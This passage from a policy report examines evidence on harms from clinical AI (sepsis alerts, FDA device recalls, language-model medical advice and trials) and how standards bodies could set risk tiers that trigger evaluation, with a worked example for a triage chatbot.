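The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7 to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But a hospital can't safely copy another's settings. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would find fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

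The last row of the table also matters, because the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. If those patients count as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. The real figure could be lower still, because the study counted only patients whose doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics, which leaves out sepsis that nobody recognised.

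False alarms also remain a burden. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Recalls and injury reports

A recall is a manufacturer's correction or withdrawal of a product that is already in use. Three studies counted recalls among the AI devices on the FDA's public list.

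| Study | Devices | Devices recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 950 | 60 (6.3%) |
| Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* | 691 | 40 (5.8%) |
| Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 903 | 43 (4.8%) |

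The three figures are similar partly because the studies examined mostly the same devices, so they don't independently confirm one another. The figures also give the share of products with a recall, not the share of patients harmed.

Many of the recalls in Lin and colleagues' data had little to do with AI. One company recalled a scanner because its lubricating grease left marks on images of the head, and another recalled a probe because its handle might crack. Three-quarters of the recalls involved software, including errors that flipped images or delivered radiation to the wrong place, but most medical software errors are not errors by an AI model.

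Lee and colleagues found that the 60 devices were recalled 182 times, some more than once, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. That is about twice the share reported for all devices cleared by the same route, which relies on similarity to an older product.

Injury reports are even harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports covering 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports linked to a set of 823 devices. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Most were about a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood sugar. These products may be unusually faulty, or their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

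Two of the 943 reports recorded a death, but the people reporting the deaths did not indicate that the device was to blame. None of the 943 stated where the event happened, and 73% did not show whether a health professional had reported it.

The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injury involving a navigation system for sinus surgery in the roughly three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News. The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the counts don't account for changes in the number of operations, and the reports don't establish that the AI caused the problems.

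### Did risk class or clinical testing predict recalls?

The studies by Lin and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues do not show whether the FDA's risk classes separate safer AI devices from more dangerous ones. Lin and colleagues recorded all 691 devices in their study as class II, the middle class, so they could not compare classes. Ren and colleagues did not analyse class. The closest substitute in their study was whether a device was eligible for review by an accredited outside body. High-risk devices are ineligible, but so are some others. The estimated recall rate for ineligible devices was 1.67 times that for eligible ones, but the 95% interval ran from 0.86 to 5.05, so there may be no true difference.

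Clinical testing looks more informative at first. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. After adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices without clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% range 1.6 to 4.7).

The difference shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for a longer list of features. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall in the first year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. Whether the product included hardware was a much stronger predictor. Companies recalled 12.1% of products with hardware and 2.1% of software-only products.

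Companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Listed companies may also sell more units, which could give users more chances to find a fault. Careful companies might both test their products thoroughly and recall them promptly, in which case recall counts would understate the benefit of testing.

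Untested devices probably have more recalls, but it is unclear how much of that difference would disappear if they were tested. There is much less evidence about patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

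### Harmful advice from language models

Language models that advise doctors often reach hospitals without device review, so recall data provide little information about them. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of how often the models' advice could hurt a patient. The test, which they expanded in 2026, uses 100 cases based on real questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice.

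For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in total. Three physicians independently rated every action on a scale from 1, meaning that taking the action could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that omitting it could. An automatic grader then checked which actions each model had recommended. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it as severe.

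In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to her immunotherapy and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and sending her to an allergy specialist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs.

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test. Omissions are hard for a busy doctor to catch because an incomplete answer can look just as convincing.

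Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical adviser who never recommends anything. Recommending nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models did. This is a very weak baseline, though, because a real doctor without AI would do something.

The percentages measure errors in the systems' answers, not injuries to patients, and a doctor might notice an error before acting on it. The researchers chose cases that mattered clinically, and the grader was strict, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it. But requiring three physicians to agree on a "severe" rating excluded some serious errors. The ranking of systems is therefore more reliable than the absolute figures. Wu and colleagues ran the tests between April and June 2026, so the results don't cover models released later.

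*No-Harm-Jury* (November 2026), a successor to NOHARM, replaces the single grader with a jury of AI models, which scored 2,849 answers on several kinds of harm. It also cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5 to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. A jury makes it cheaper to test each new model, but its verdicts need checking, because AI judges hardly agreed at all on absolute scores in earlier research cited in the paper. NOHARM's grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, probably because it only had to look for specific actions that experts had already rated.

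### Trials with doctors and patients

Testing a model's advice doesn't show what doctors will do with it, so Wu and colleagues randomly assigned 101 physicians' cases to three conditions: ordinary reference sources, access to GPT-5.4, or any resource they liked. The physicians wrote better treatment plans when they could use AI, but some ignored it, and those who used it often left out good suggestions. Even with AI, they scored below the best models alone. Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians or the model achieved.

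*A large language model for complex cardiology care* also found a benefit in a randomised trial, in which general cardiologists made fewer errors overall with help from a language model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, which they usually noticed. In a smaller study of written cases, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists with a language model were 1.5 times as accurate as pharmacists alone at detecting seriously harmful prescribing errors.

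All three studies measured clinicians' work, not patients' health. Two studies in Kenya by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues came closer to measuring effects on patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics where a language model commented on clinicians' notes. They found actively harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the clinician's first draft contained a risk that the final version fully removed. The model may therefore have prevented more problems than it caused, but these counts give a minor risk the same weight as a deadly one.

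The follow-up, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians, about half of whom had the language model. The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days.

| | Patients analysed | Treatment failures |
|---|---|---|
| With the language model | 4,693 | 102 (2.2%) |
| Without it | 4,654 | 94 (2.0%) |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval was from 45% lower to 8% higher. This equals a range from about 90 fewer failures to 16 more per 10,000 patients. The investigators judged that the model caused no serious adverse events. A trial of this size would probably miss a very rare disaster, but its results make a large increase in ordinary treatment failures unlikely.

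The trial also shows why the 7.8% from the earlier review is not a rate of injury. Some harmful advice never reaches the patient, some patients recover despite it, and the tool may help other patients.

### A worked assessment of a sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients, 7% of whom have sepsis. Its alert flags 33% of those with sepsis, as Epic's first model did in the 2021 test, and wrongly flags 17% of those without it.

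| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 231 | 1,581 |
| No alert | 469 | 7,719 |

It is tempting to blame the alert for all 469 missed cases. But without the alert, nobody would have received a warning about those patients either. A missed case adds harm only if staff would otherwise have acted sooner, for example because a nurse took the alert's silence as reassurance. The added harm is:

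extra deaths = 469 × share of missed patients treated later because of the alert × added risk of death from the delay

The values below for the last two factors are assumptions rather than measurements, and each spans a tenfold range. For comparison, about 10% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital.

| Share of missed patients treated later | Delay adds 1 percentage point to the risk of death | 3 points | 10 points |
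|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 deaths | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 3% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.4 | 4.7 |

The estimate ranges from one death in 200,000 admissions to almost one in 2,000. Measuring the alert's accuracy more precisely would hardly change it. If the alert's sensitivity turned out to be 35% instead of 33%, the expected deaths would fall by only 3%. Comparing the alert with perfect detection instead of ordinary care would cause a much larger error, because counting every missed case as a delay caused by the alert would raise the middle estimate from 0.42 deaths to 14.

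### Adding the benefits and the false alarms

The alert also gets some patients treated sooner, though doctors have often already spotted the patients it finds. If 10% of those 231 patients are treated sooner, and avoiding a delay lowers their risk of death by the same 3 percentage points, the alert prevents 0.69 deaths. If one false alarm in 10,000 leads to a death, through unnecessary treatment or by drawing staff away from another patient, the 1,581 false alarms cause 0.16 deaths.

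net lives saved = 0.69 − 0.42 − 0.16 = 0.11 per 10,000 admissions

The next table changes one assumption at a time across a tenfold range. A minus sign means that the alert costs lives.

| Assumption | Middle value | Net lives saved at the low value | At the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found patients treated sooner | 10% | −0.37 (3%) | +1.50 (30%) |
| Missed patients treated later | 3% | +0.39 (1%) | −0.87 (10%) |
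| Effect of a delay on the risk of death | 3 points | −0.07 (1 point) | +0.74 (10 points) |
| False alarms that lead to a death | 1 in 10,000 | +0.22 (1 in 30,000) | −0.26 (1 in 3,000) |

Any of the four can turn a helpful alert into a harmful one. A hospital deciding whether to keep the alert should therefore study how staff respond to it.

Counting deaths would be a poor way to do this, because about 70 of the 700 sepsis patients would die with or without the alert, and no realistic trial could detect a difference of 0.11 deaths. The effect on treatment is easier to detect, because in the middle case the alert speeds up care for 23 patients and delays it for 14. The hospital could introduce the alert on randomly chosen wards first and compare how quickly patients receive antibiotics on wards with and without it. It would also have to record unnecessary treatment, which faster prescribing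 can increase.

### Who gains and who loses

A group of patients can be worse off even when the net effect is a benefit. Wong and colleagues think Epic's new model is probably better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. In the example, suppose the alert finds 45% of the 400 cases that begin in the emergency department and 17% of the 300 that begin on the wards. It still finds 231 of the 700 cases overall.

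| Where sepsis begins | Found | Missed | Treated sooner | Treated later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 180 | 220 | 18 | 7 |
| Wards | 51 | 249 | 5 | 7 |

Emergency patients clearly benefit, while slightly more ward patients are harmed than helped. The hospital could use the alert only in the emergency department, an option it would overlook if it saw only the total.

The same check is necessary for age, sex and ethnicity. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in accuracy between such groups except those that matched their rates of sepsis. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe another algorithm that systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending on a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need.

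### When a better model makes care worse

Suppose the hospital replaces its alert with one that finds 60% of cases and raises no more false alarms than the old one. It finds 420 patients and misses 280. If staff behave as before, 42 patients get treatment sooner and about 8 get it later, compared with 23 and 14 under the old alert.

But staff may trust the new alert more because it is usually right. If they then check other patients less often, so that the alert delays treatment for 15% of the cases it misses instead of 3%, the number treated later rises to 42. The gain from the alert then disappears, even though it finds nearly twice as many cases as the old one.

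Over-reliance on AI is a real problem, although the 15% figure is invented. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite, advice from a deliberately biased AI model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image the model had relied on did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. The study used written cases, so it doesn't show how often over-reliance injures patients in practice. A hospital could find out more by regularly reviewing sepsis cases that its alert missed and checking whether staff take longer to recognise them than they did before they had the alert.

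## How could a standards body set the levels that trigger regulation or evaluation?

Standards bodies already set levels of this kind for government computers, industrial safety equipment and cars. They had to decide what to grade and where each level should begin, and someone else usually had to make the standards binding. A standards body would face the same problems with AI.

### Federal computers: the highest grade counts

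US federal agencies must grade their information systems, except national security systems, by how much damage a security failure could do. They consider what would happen if someone saw information they shouldn't (a loss of confidentiality), changed or destroyed it (integrity), or if nobody could access it (availability). NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, defines three grades.

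| Grade | Expected effect | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

Suppose a federal hospital rates how much harm a security failure in its sepsis alert system could cause. A leak of records would have a moderate impact, and so would an outage, because nurses would still do their rounds. But a false laboratory result could kill someone, so the impact of a loss of integrity is high. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, then requires the hospital to start from the strictest of three sets of security controls, which it can tailor to its circumstances.

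Taking the highest grade prevents mild ratings from diluting a severe one, which can happen in a weighted score. But the method is coarse, since a system with one high grade gets the same level as a system with three. The grades also leave out likelihood, and agencies consider threats and weaknesses separately.

Congress ordered this scheme in 2002 but asked only for "a range of risk levels". NIST chose the number of levels and wrote the definitions. In *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization*, Radack (2004) reports that more than thirty individuals and groups commented. The Secretary of Commerce then approved the result. The 2002 law binds agencies and the contractors who run systems for them, with no provision for waivers. Private companies can choose to use the scheme.

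### Industrial equipment: bands of failure rates

IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, grades safety functions, such as a valve that has to open before a pressure vessel bursts, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The testing company Intertek (2026) lists the numerical bands for these levels.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function is in frequent or constant use | Chance of dangerous failure when needed, if the function is rarely used |
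|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |

A function in constant use fails dangerously about once in 11 years at the least strict limit of safety integrity level (SIL) 1, and about once in 11,000 years at the least strict limit of SIL 4.

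Engineers choose the level by comparing the risk without the safety function to the risk they can tolerate. In an example from IEC (2022), an accident would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function that fails one time in 80 falls in SIL 1 and would reduce that to one death in 800 years. If the tolerable rate were one death in 5,000 years, the function could fail only one time in 500, which requires SIL 2.

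Engineers can't use the bands to decide whether 800 years or 5,000 is good enough. IEC defines tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so the engineers have to get that number from another source.

An IEC committee wrote the standard, and the organisation approved the second edition by vote, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical / electronic / programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. But the British safety regulator, HSE, treats it as the general benchmark of good practice, according to HSE's *Functional safety*. HSE also tells its inspectors that the process-industry version represents good practice. A chemical company that ignores that version will probably have to show an inspector that it has reduced its risks as far as reasonably practicable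 in some other way.

Failure rates are better suited to parts that wear out than to software, whose design errors are present from the start. In a study of 34 control system incidents cited by the IEC, 44% of the primary causes were mistakes in the specification, which more reliable parts would not have prevented.

An AI system's errors come from its design and training, but testers can measure how often they occur across many cases. A sepsis alert might miss the same patient every time it is run and still have a miss rate of 4% across all patients. That rate is useful for setting a trigger level as long as future patients resemble the ones in the test.

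### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electronics in cars. Its levels do not depend on a failure rate. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous.
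- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible for the driver to control).

Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* includes a grid that converts the three ratings into a level, and adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 is level D, the strictest; 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A hazard with a lower total needs only ordinary quality management, and one rated zero on any scale falls outside the standard's safety process.

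A car using adaptive cruise control may hit the car in front when it leaves the highway on a tight curve, because its radar can't detect far enough round the bend. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016), a report for the US car safety regulator, rates this hazard S3 for severity and E2 for exposure. The standard's examples suggest C0 or C1 for controllability, because the driver can brake. The total is then at most 6, so a potentially fatal hazard gets no safety level. If drivers turned out to be bad at taking over, the controllability rating could be C3 and the level would be B.

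Van Eikema Hommes could not tell what evidence supported the lower rating, and suggested using severity alone when there are no valid data on the other two scales. However, the standard requires engineers to use the worst driving situation, so another situation could still raise the final level.

Industry experts on an ISO committee wrote ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics published in 2011. It defines safety as the absence of "unreasonable risk" but doesn't define how much risk is unreasonable. The standard is voluntary, and binding US car safety standards use separate pass-or-fail tests. The US National Academies pointed out that litigation already gives carmakers a strong reason to make their electronics safe.

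Companies can disagree about levels when no official assigns them. Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard, “Road Vehicles”*, reported that carmakers rated the same component inconsistently and suggested that the government might help classify components. But the same component can need different levels in different cars, so an official would have to look at the whole vehicle.

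### How a level becomes binding

A legislature can tell an agency to set the levels, as Congress did with NIST's security categories. The agency can then revise them without a new law. But if the legislature doesn't explain what the levels are meant to achieve, nobody can judge whether the agency chose them well.

A law can also cite a standard, but the levels may become obsolete if it cites a specific edition. If it instead cites the latest edition, as Colorado and Texas did with NIST's AI framework, the standards body can in effect amend the law by revising the standard.

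In the EU, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write a standard that supports a law. If the Commission then lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies may comply in another way, but then they have to show that they meet the requirements. Pilz's *EN 61508* notes that the European edition of IEC 61508 is not harmonised, so following it alone gives a machine builder no presumption of conformity. EN 62061, which adapts IEC 61508 for machinery, is harmonised.

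Buyers and insurers can enforce the levels without a new law. A public hospital could require an outside evaluator to test any AI product above a certain tier before buying it, and an insurer could require the same before covering it. This can work quickly, but it protects some people better than others. If a product injures 100 people a year and only five win compensation, the insurer has a financial reason to care about only those five people.

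### Europe's standard has no number in it

CEN and CENELEC began work on an AI risk management standard, prEN 18228, on 9 April 2024. They sent a draft to their members for comment in May 2026 (CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). Finland collected comments until 9 July (SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026)) and Germany until 11 November (DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026)). The standard was therefore still a draft late in 2026, and following it gave companies no presumption of conformity.

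StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)* explains that the draft standard covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life. But DIN, the German standards institute, says in a summary that the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Providers have to set their own objective criteria. NIST's framework and ISO 14971 don't specify acceptable levels either, and harmonising prEN 18228 would not add them.

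A companion standard on quality management is further along. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the formal vote closed in June, but lists the standard as not harmonised. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses until December 2027, partly to allow time for the standards to be finished. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes to the AI Act are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

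### Bills in the US Congress

Congress has considered giving NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, a larger role in regulating private companies' AI. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, with colleagues from both parties, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. The bill had two main tiers:

- "High-impact" systems make important decisions about matters such as housing, jobs, credit or healthcare. Companies using them would have sent transparency reports to the Commerce Department.
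- "Critical-impact" systems serve purposes such as running critical infrastructure or criminal justice. Companies would have assessed their risks and certified that they met testing standards issued by the department.

Congress would therefore have defined the tiers in words and left the tests to the experts. NIST would also have advised other agencies on overseeing high-impact systems. A Senate committee approved the bill in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted, and the bill lapsed in January 2025.

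The VET AI Act, which Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced in 2024, would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. It lapsed at the same time. Neither bill would have had NIST choose a numerical level of harm at which duties begin. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will also lapse.

### A worked design for a triage chatbot

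Suppose a legislature wants risk tiers for chatbots that tell people whether to go to hospital, see a doctor this week or stay at home. The figures below are invented.

The unit of harm could be a dangerous delay, in which the chatbot tells someone who needs prompt care to wait. Doctors can identify these cases from the conversation and the person's later diagnosis. Deaths would be a more direct measure, but they are rarer and often have several causes.

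The next step is to sort delays by whether they could lead to temporary harm, lasting injury or death. The legislature then sets bands for the number of delays per year in each class.

| What the delay could cause | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary harm | Under 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Lasting injury | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
| Death | Under 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |

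The chatbot has 1 million conversations a year. Doctors review 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and find 33 dangerous delays. The evaluator works out a 95% upper bound on the rate of each kind and multiplies it by the yearly number of conversations:

| What the delay could cause | Found in 10,000 | Upper bound on the rate | Upper bound per year | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary harm | 30 | 0.41% | 4,100 | 1 |
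| Lasting injury | 3 | 0.078% | 780 | 1 |
| Death | 0 | 0.03% | 300 | 2 |

The chatbot is in tier 2 because the highest result counts, as with the federal security categories. It may never have caused a potentially fatal delay, but 10,000 conversations are too few to show that it causes fewer than 100 a year. A company with no test results would have to assume that every conversation fails, which would put all but the smallest products in tier 3.

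At five minutes per conversation, the review takes about 830 hours. If doctors cost $150 an hour, the company pays about $125,000.

Each tier then needs its own evaluation:

| Tier | Evaluation |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company runs the test and publishes the results and the number of conversations |
| 2 | An outside evaluator draws a new sample and repeats the test every year |
| 3 | The evaluator also runs a trial comparing patients with and without the chatbot, and the regulator decides whether the net harm is tolerable |

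The bands leave out people whom the chatbot sends to hospital sooner than they would have gone on their own. This benefit could easily outweigh the delays, but measuring it takes a trial, and requiring a trial from every small company would defeat the purpose of the tiers. The regulator should consider the benefit before restricting a chatbot in tier 3.

The company would have to repeat the assessment if any of these things happened:

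- The number of conversations came within 20% of the next boundary.
- The company changed the model, its instructions or its safeguards.
- The chatbot became available to a new group, such as children or speakers of another language.
- Reported delays exceeded the upper bound.
- A year had passed.

### More users or a new model

A chatbot can change tier even if its accuracy stays the same. The next table shows the potentially fatal delays, which determine the tier in the first case.

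| Situation | Conversations per year | Reviewed | Potentially fatal delays found | Upper bound per year | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1 million | 10,000 | 0 | 300 | 2 |
| More users | 5 million | 10,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 3 |
| More users and more testing | 5 million | 40,000 | 0 | 370 | 2 |
| New model, small test | 1 million | 2,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 3 |
| New model, full test | 1 million | 10,000 | 6 | 1,200 | 3 |

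The company can plan for growth, because it knows that tier 3 begins at about 3.3 million conversations unless it tests more. A model update is harder to plan for, because the old results describe the old model and the company has to start the count again.

A general assistant that answers 10 million health questions a week would almost always be in tier 3. To move it to a lower tier, its developer would have to review about 1.6 million conversations and find no potentially fatal delay. Tier 3 requires a trial rather than banning the assistant, and a trial is most useful when hundreds of millions of conversations depend on the result. That is a reason to require one even from an assistant that could be safer per conversation than its small rivals, though this may seem unfair.

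Counting total harm creates the opposite problem for small products. Suppose a chatbot with 5,000 conversations a year makes a potentially fatal error in 20 of the 2,000 that doctors review. The upper bound is about 73 such errors a year, which puts the product in tier 1, even though the risk in each conversation is roughly 1%. The standard therefore also needs a limit per conversation. For example, any product whose upper bound is above 1 in 1,000 conversations could start in tier 2.

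### Who chooses the boundary?

Setting the threshold at 100 potentially fatal delays means choosing how much danger to accept in return for quick, cheap advice. Statisticians have no special authority to make that choice, and critics can fairly object if a standards committee makes it for everyone.

The usual reply is to divide the work. The legislature sets the tolerance and the boundaries, because voters can remove its members, and the standards body decides how to sample conversations, rate errors and calculate the result. This is a good division, but those technical choices can also change a system's tier. If the standards body chose a 50% upper bound instead of a 95% one, the original chatbot's upper bound would fall from 300 potentially fatal delays to 69, and it would move from tier 2 to tier 1 and no longer need an outside evaluation.

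The legislature should therefore set the confidence level along with the boundaries, or have an accountable official approve both, as the Commerce Secretary did with the federal security categories. Politicians may still avoid setting the level, since few want to vote on how many potentially fatal errors to allow. A regulator could instead propose the level and let the legislature reject it. If the rules omit the level, someone still has to choose it. Under the European draft, the company does, and the signatories of the White House Accord are likewise writing their own minimum standards.

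### Do companies dominate the committees?

Writing standards takes months of expert time, which a large company can pay for more easily than a patients' group. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical board asked for small groups of "already active experts" to finish delayed AI standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Such groups can work faster, but people who couldn't afford to take part earlier are unlikely to be in them.

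Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner or liaison organisations that could comment on the quality management draft, including trade unions, consumer representatives and equality bodies, but national standards bodies cast the votes. CEN and CENELEC (2025) also allowed the AI standards to skip the final vote if the first was positive, in which case the committee would deal with comments only in the next edition. A standard could then be published with a serious flaw that a consumer group had found. The two organisations called skipping the final vote an exceptional and temporary measure.

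On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how EU standards for AI are made (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Publishing drafts, comments and the reasons for rejecting comments would help outsiders see who influenced what. Public money for patients' and consumers' representatives would help more, because reading a technical draft properly takes a specialist.

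Excluding companies would be a mistake, since they know how their systems fail and which tests are practical. Their influence is most dangerous over the boundaries, because they gain directly from lenient ones. Outsiders can check a biased test method by running a different test on the same chatbot, but no experiment can show that a risk tolerance is too high. This is another reason the committee should not set the boundaries.

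### Can standards keep up with AI?

Standards like these have taken years to write, apply and revise. Congress ordered the federal security categories in December 2002, and agencies had until March 2007 to meet the requirements attached to them. The second edition of IEC 61508 came twelve years after the first. The European AI draft has already taken more than two and a half years, during which developers have replaced their leading models several times. AEI recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules can't keep pace with AI.

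Transparency is a sensible first step, and a count of errors and conversations would be useful whether or not tiers followed. But some parts of a standard go out of date much more slowly than others. A limit on training compute loses its meaning as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute. A limit of 100 potentially fatal delays means the same for next year's chatbot as for this year's, though the test for measuring them will need updating. NIST made this separation in its federal scheme, where it reviews the security controls at least once a year without having to redefine low, moderate and high.

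A standards body could also publish provisional levels quickly, with a review after perhaps 18 months. The first numbers would probably be wrong, but the evaluations they triggered would produce the data needed to correct them. The levels should stay in force until new ones replace them. If they expired automatically, companies that disliked them would gain by delaying the review.

If levels are provisional, a company might spend a year preparing for a tier that the regulator then abolishes. It would therefore make sense for provisional levels to trigger only evaluations, with bans and expensive redesigns reserved for levels that a review has confirmed.

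### Aiming just below the line

Any boundary gives companies a reason to stay under it, which is sometimes what the regulator wants. Patients benefit if the chatbot company gets into tier 1 by making fewer errors, but not if it only changes how the errors are counted.

A company could get into a lower tier by splitting its service. Suppose twelve firms sell the same chatbot under different names, and each has 300,000 conversations a year. With the original test results, each firm's upper bound is 90 potentially fatal delays, which puts it in tier 1. Together they have 3.6 million conversations and an upper bound of about 1,080, which is tier 3. The standard should therefore add up the use of products that share a model, at least when the same fault could affect them all.

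A company could also repeat its test until it got a good result. If the true rate of potentially fatal delays is 0.03%, a sample of 10,000 has only a 5% chance of containing none. With ten samples, the chance that at least one contains none rises to 40%. Requiring companies to register every test before they run it, and to report all the results, removes most of this advantage.

Outside auditors can draw the samples themselves and check the usage figures against server logs. They should also inspect some tier 1 products at random, because any product that a company has successfully disguised as low-risk will be in that tier. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could assign the auditors, charge companies a common fee, and have a second team repeat some audits without seeing the first team's result. If the two teams often put the same chatbot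 in different tiers, the method needs fixing before anyone bases heavier duties on it.
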